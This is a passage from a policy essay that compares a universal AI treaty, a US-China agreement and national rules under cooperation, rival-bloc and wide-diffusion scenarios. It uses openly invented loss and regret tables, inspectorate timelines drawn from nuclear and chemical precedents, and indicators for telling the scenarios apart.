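The treaty does best here. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, would both admit inspectors. Smaller countries would have a vote, so they would have less reason to host developers trying to avoid the rules. The remaining losses come from the cost of inspections, delays to useful technology and the chance that somebody abuses the inspectors' access.

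An agreement between the two leading powers would work nearly as well, since it would cover most of the same computers. But it wouldn't bind other countries, and some would resent rules they had no part in writing. A wealthy government outside the agreement could buy chips and invite developers to work there.

Leaders might be ready to accept limits, but under national rules that opportunity would be wasted because neither side could send inspectors, so each would have to take the other's word. Even if the scientific panel persuaded both sides that the danger was real, they could still race out of mistrust, as in the stag hunt.

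#### If rival blocs form

A breakdown in relations between the blocs would weaken the treaty most. Each bloc would suspect the other's inspectors of spying and would shield its allies from penalties. Countries that had cut back their own work because they trusted the inspections might learn too late that a rival had cheated.

The agreement between Washington and Beijing is less vulnerable, because even bitter rivals want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline and limits on missiles through periods of high tension. Allies could keep using common standards within each bloc because their companies would need them for trade. A secret AI training run would still be much harder for Washington and Beijing to detect than a missile silo, and either could walk away from the agreement, as Russia did from the monitoring under New START.

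National rules would do only slightly worse. They don't need a rival's consent, so governments could keep testing models and punishing careless companies at home, though companies would argue that every domestic rule helped the enemy. The scientific panel would probably split or lose its access to evidence, and nothing would restrain the race between the blocs.

#### If dangerous AI spreads widely

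The treaty's advantage is that it would oblige every government to police its own territory, so a developer expelled from one country couldn't legally start again in another. Inspectors would still miss small groups using ordinary computers, and some governments would lack the money or skill to enforce the rules.

The United States and China could control their own companies and withhold chips from others, but they would have no authority over a laboratory in a third country. Standards among their allies would constrain foreign companies that wanted to sell in those countries, but not a criminal group using a free model.

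National rules would leave the most gaps, because attackers could work from whichever country regulated least. Shared incident reports would be more valuable in this scenario than in the other two, since a hospital could protect itself against an attack that had already hit a hospital abroad. The reports would help people respond to attacks but would stop few of them.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

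The losses below are invented to reflect the arguments above, on a scale from 0 for the best possible result to 100 for the worst. They can show how a choice depends on its assumptions, but they aren't estimates of risk.

| Invented losses | Cooperation | Rival blocs | Wide diffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | 10 | 70 | 40 | 40.0 |
| US–China agreement | 20 | 45 | 60 | 41.7 |
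| National rules | 45 | 50 | 65 | 53.3 |

If the three worlds are equally likely, the treaty has the lowest average loss by a small margin. A planner who doesn't trust any probabilities might use minimax regret instead. An option's regret in a world is how much worse it does there than the best option for that world. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Cooperation | Rival blocs | Wide diffusion | Largest |
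|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| US–China agreement | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| National rules | 35 | 5 | 25 | 35 |

Minimising the largest regret favours the US–China agreement, because the treaty does so badly among rival blocs. If the treaty's loss in that world were 60 instead of 70, its largest regret would fall to 15 and both methods would favour the treaty. The preferred arrangement changes at a loss of 65. With these numbers, the choice depends on a judgement of how badly a universal treaty would fail if the great powers became enemies.

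Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began during the Cold War and continued through it, which suggests that a treaty can survive rivalry between hostile blocs. But both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the inspectors never had to examine the superpowers' own weapons programmes. A treaty on advanced AI would have to bind the countries leading its development. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging about controlling third countries but offers very little evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would keep their laboratories open to each other.

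Euratom, the European nuclear agency, has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's. The drafters of an AI treaty could similarly let each region continue inspections under common rules if the central body stopped working. Members could also agree in advance which duties would survive a great power's withdrawal, so that the remaining members didn't have to negotiate during a crisis.

The average also depends on the probabilities assigned to the scenarios. If the planner thinks rival blocs are more than 37.5 per cent likely, and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two scenarios, the US–China agreement has the lower expected loss. National rules do worse than that agreement in all three scenarios, so no set of probabilities could favour them here. They still merit attention, because governments can adopt them now and keep them under either of the other arrangements.

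Under minimax regret, a government can also change the recommendation by adding an option it has no intention of taking. Suppose it adds an option that spends everything on defences, with invented losses of 60, 70 and 20. The new option's largest regret is 50, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it reduces the lowest loss available under wide diffusion from 40 to 20, which raises the US–China agreement's largest regret to 40. The treaty's largest regret stays at 25, so the treaty becomes the recommended option instead of the agreement. A government should therefore use regret to find the assumptions that matter and be wary of relying on the rule to make the decision.

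### Would an inspectorate arrive in time?

This comparison assumes that the arrangements already exist. Earlier inspectorates took a long time to build, although how long depends on which proposal is treated as the starting point.

| Starting point | Working inspectorate | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Baruch Plan, 1946 | First comprehensive safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1972 | 26 |
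| Nuclear: President Eisenhower proposes an agency, 1953 | The same agreement, 1972 | 19 |
| Chemical: Geneva disarmament talks take up the subject, 1968 | OPCW begins inspections, 1997 | 29 |
| Chemical: American draft treaty, 1984 | OPCW begins inspections, 1997 | 13 |

Some inspections began earlier than the table suggests. The IAEA opened in 1957 and checked individual reactors and shipments before it had the right to inspect all of a country's nuclear material. For biological weapons, governments began negotiating an inspection system in 1995 and still have none.

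An AI inspectorate would begin work in 2039 at the fastest of these rates and in 2055 at the slowest, counting from the proposals at the UN in September 2026.

Forecasts made in 2026 for advanced AI cover much of the same period but refer to different milestones. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, according to its July list of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more demanding than automating research at one company. The median date among experts is 2050, on the condition that such AI arrives this century. The institute says its experts may be substantially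 underestimating progress.

An inspectorate that opened in 2039 would start work seven years after the Metaculus date and 11 years before the experts' median. Governments might move faster than they did on chemical weapons, since they have earlier examples to copy. But some of the tools, such as chips that measure their own computation, are still years away.

Delay changes the earlier comparison. Suppose governments rely on national rules until something better is ready, a US–China agreement takes three years and a treaty takes 13. Averaging the invented losses over the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 gives this:

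| Average yearly loss, invented | Cooperation | Rival blocs | Wide diffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty after 13 years | 29.0 | 59.2 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| US–China agreement after 3 years | 23.1 | 45.6 | 60.6 | 43.1 |
| US–China agreement after 3 years, replaced by a treaty after 13 unless blocs have formed | 18.5 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 38.5 |

The US–China agreement now beats the treaty on average and on regret, and it still does if the treaty's loss under rivalry falls to 60. Starting with the agreement and adding the treaty later does better than either alone. This option depends on governments drafting the treaty and training inspectors during the 13 years, even though they may never use either. The table treats every year as equally dangerous, so if AI becomes much more dangerous in the early 2030s, the earlier start is worth more than it suggests.

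Starting with a partial agreement can make a broader one harder to reach, a risk the table leaves out. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The fallout that had alarmed the public diminished, and so did the pressure for a complete ban. States didn't finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has never entered into force. A US–China agreement could likewise make AI look like a solved problem, or suit the two powers so well that they refused to let anyone else in. Governments could guard against this by writing a date for wider negotiations into the agreement, though the two powers could ignore it.

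Inspection methods also have to keep pace with technology after inspections begin. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a contest between AI that helps a state hide a bomb programme and AI that helps others find it. Faster design work does not remove the physical limits on producing nuclear material, but the risk rises steeply if governments delay major improvements in detection beyond about the third year. The paper measures risk as the expected number, R, of undetected attempts in ten years, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). An R of 0.4 gives a probability of about 33 per cent, and halving R with better detectors would reduce it to about 18 per cent. The formula treats attempts as independent, but the paper acknowledges that real ones aren't. A state that learned of a neighbour's secret programme might well start its own.

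### Steps worth taking in any world

Tracing AI agents to whoever runs them is one of the measures that would help in any scenario, mostly because they don't need a rival's permission. *Architecture Without an Architect* calls for minimal transparency rules so that people can attribute an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Under a cooperative treaty, inspectors would use such records to decide whom to question. Between hostile blocs, the records could help a government tell a runaway test from an attack, if it trusted them. Criminals would remove the identifying marks, but after an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, investigators could at least rule out law-abiding developers quickly.

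According to the same work, the biggest gap in AI governance is the lack of red lines, especially for AI that nobody could control or contain. A red line is harder to use in every scenario because rivals have to agree on where it lies. A government can still forbid its own companies to cross one, and it has a selfish reason to do so if its own citizens would be the first victims.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend protecting computer systems, restricting access to DNA synthesis tools and detecting new pathogens sooner. These defences work against a hostile state, a small group or an accident. They also recommend identifying decisions in which governments should limit the use of AI, such as whether to launch nuclear missiles. A country that limits AI in these decisions is less likely to start a war because of a software error, whatever its rival does. Some military planners would object that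 this slows the country's response and so invites attack. That objection is weaker for countries with missile submarines, which can retaliate after a first strike.

Preparing inspectors is also worthwhile, though the case for it is less direct. Laboratories in several countries could practise measuring training runs and handling company secrets for far less than the cost of a single large data centre. If the world split into rival blocs, each could still use the methods at home. By contrast, a worldwide chip registry is worth funding only in some scenarios. Rival blocs would hide their chips from it, and if the technology spread widely, dangerous systems might run on too few chips to show up in it.

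### Signs of which world is arriving

Governments following a staged plan need a way to tell which scenario is unfolding. They should write down the signs of each one in advance, because officials who have spent years on a treaty will be tempted to explain away bad news.

| World | Sign | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Washington and Beijing publish what counts as an AI incident and who answers an alert | Neither has done so |
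| Cooperation | One of them accepts a limit that slows its own companies | No example |
| Rival blocs | Countries must accept one side's rules or supply chain to keep their access to AI | Partly visible in American efforts to build supply chains without China |
| Rival blocs | Votes on neutral technical bodies divide along political lines | Visible in the 79–57 vote on Russia's draft |
| Wide diffusion | Open models match the leaders within months | OpenAI expects comparable open models soon |
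| Wide diffusion | Small groups carry out attacks that once needed a state | To be judged from incident reports, which few governments require |

In the Centre for Future Generations' story, an open-weight developer matches the leading company's breakthrough after four months. If the actual lag between leading and open-weight developers kept shrinking towards four months, that would be a stronger warning than any single release, since one developer might have been lucky.

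Other evidence also points to blocs. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute counts four competing models of AI governance that appeared within a fortnight in July 2026, and argues that countries without frontier developers in effect have to choose someone else's. Esade, a Spanish business school, says in its summary of scenarios for 2035 that current dynamics point towards "regressive" global governance. The September agreement to set up an incident channel and the November meeting in Shenzhen are evidence against blocs, but neither has yet required either government to give anything up.

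A planner can act on such signs without being certain. Suppose the three worlds seem equally likely, and then a sign appears that is twice as likely in the world of rival blocs as in either of the others. The probability of rival blocs rises from a third to a half, which is above the 37.5 per cent at which the US–China agreement starts to do better than the treaty on average. Several signs that share one cause, such as a quarrel over Taiwan, shouldn't count separately. The worlds can also overlap, as Samson and colleagues say of their own scenarios. For example, if rival blocs released powerful open models to win allies, they would also cause wide diffusion.
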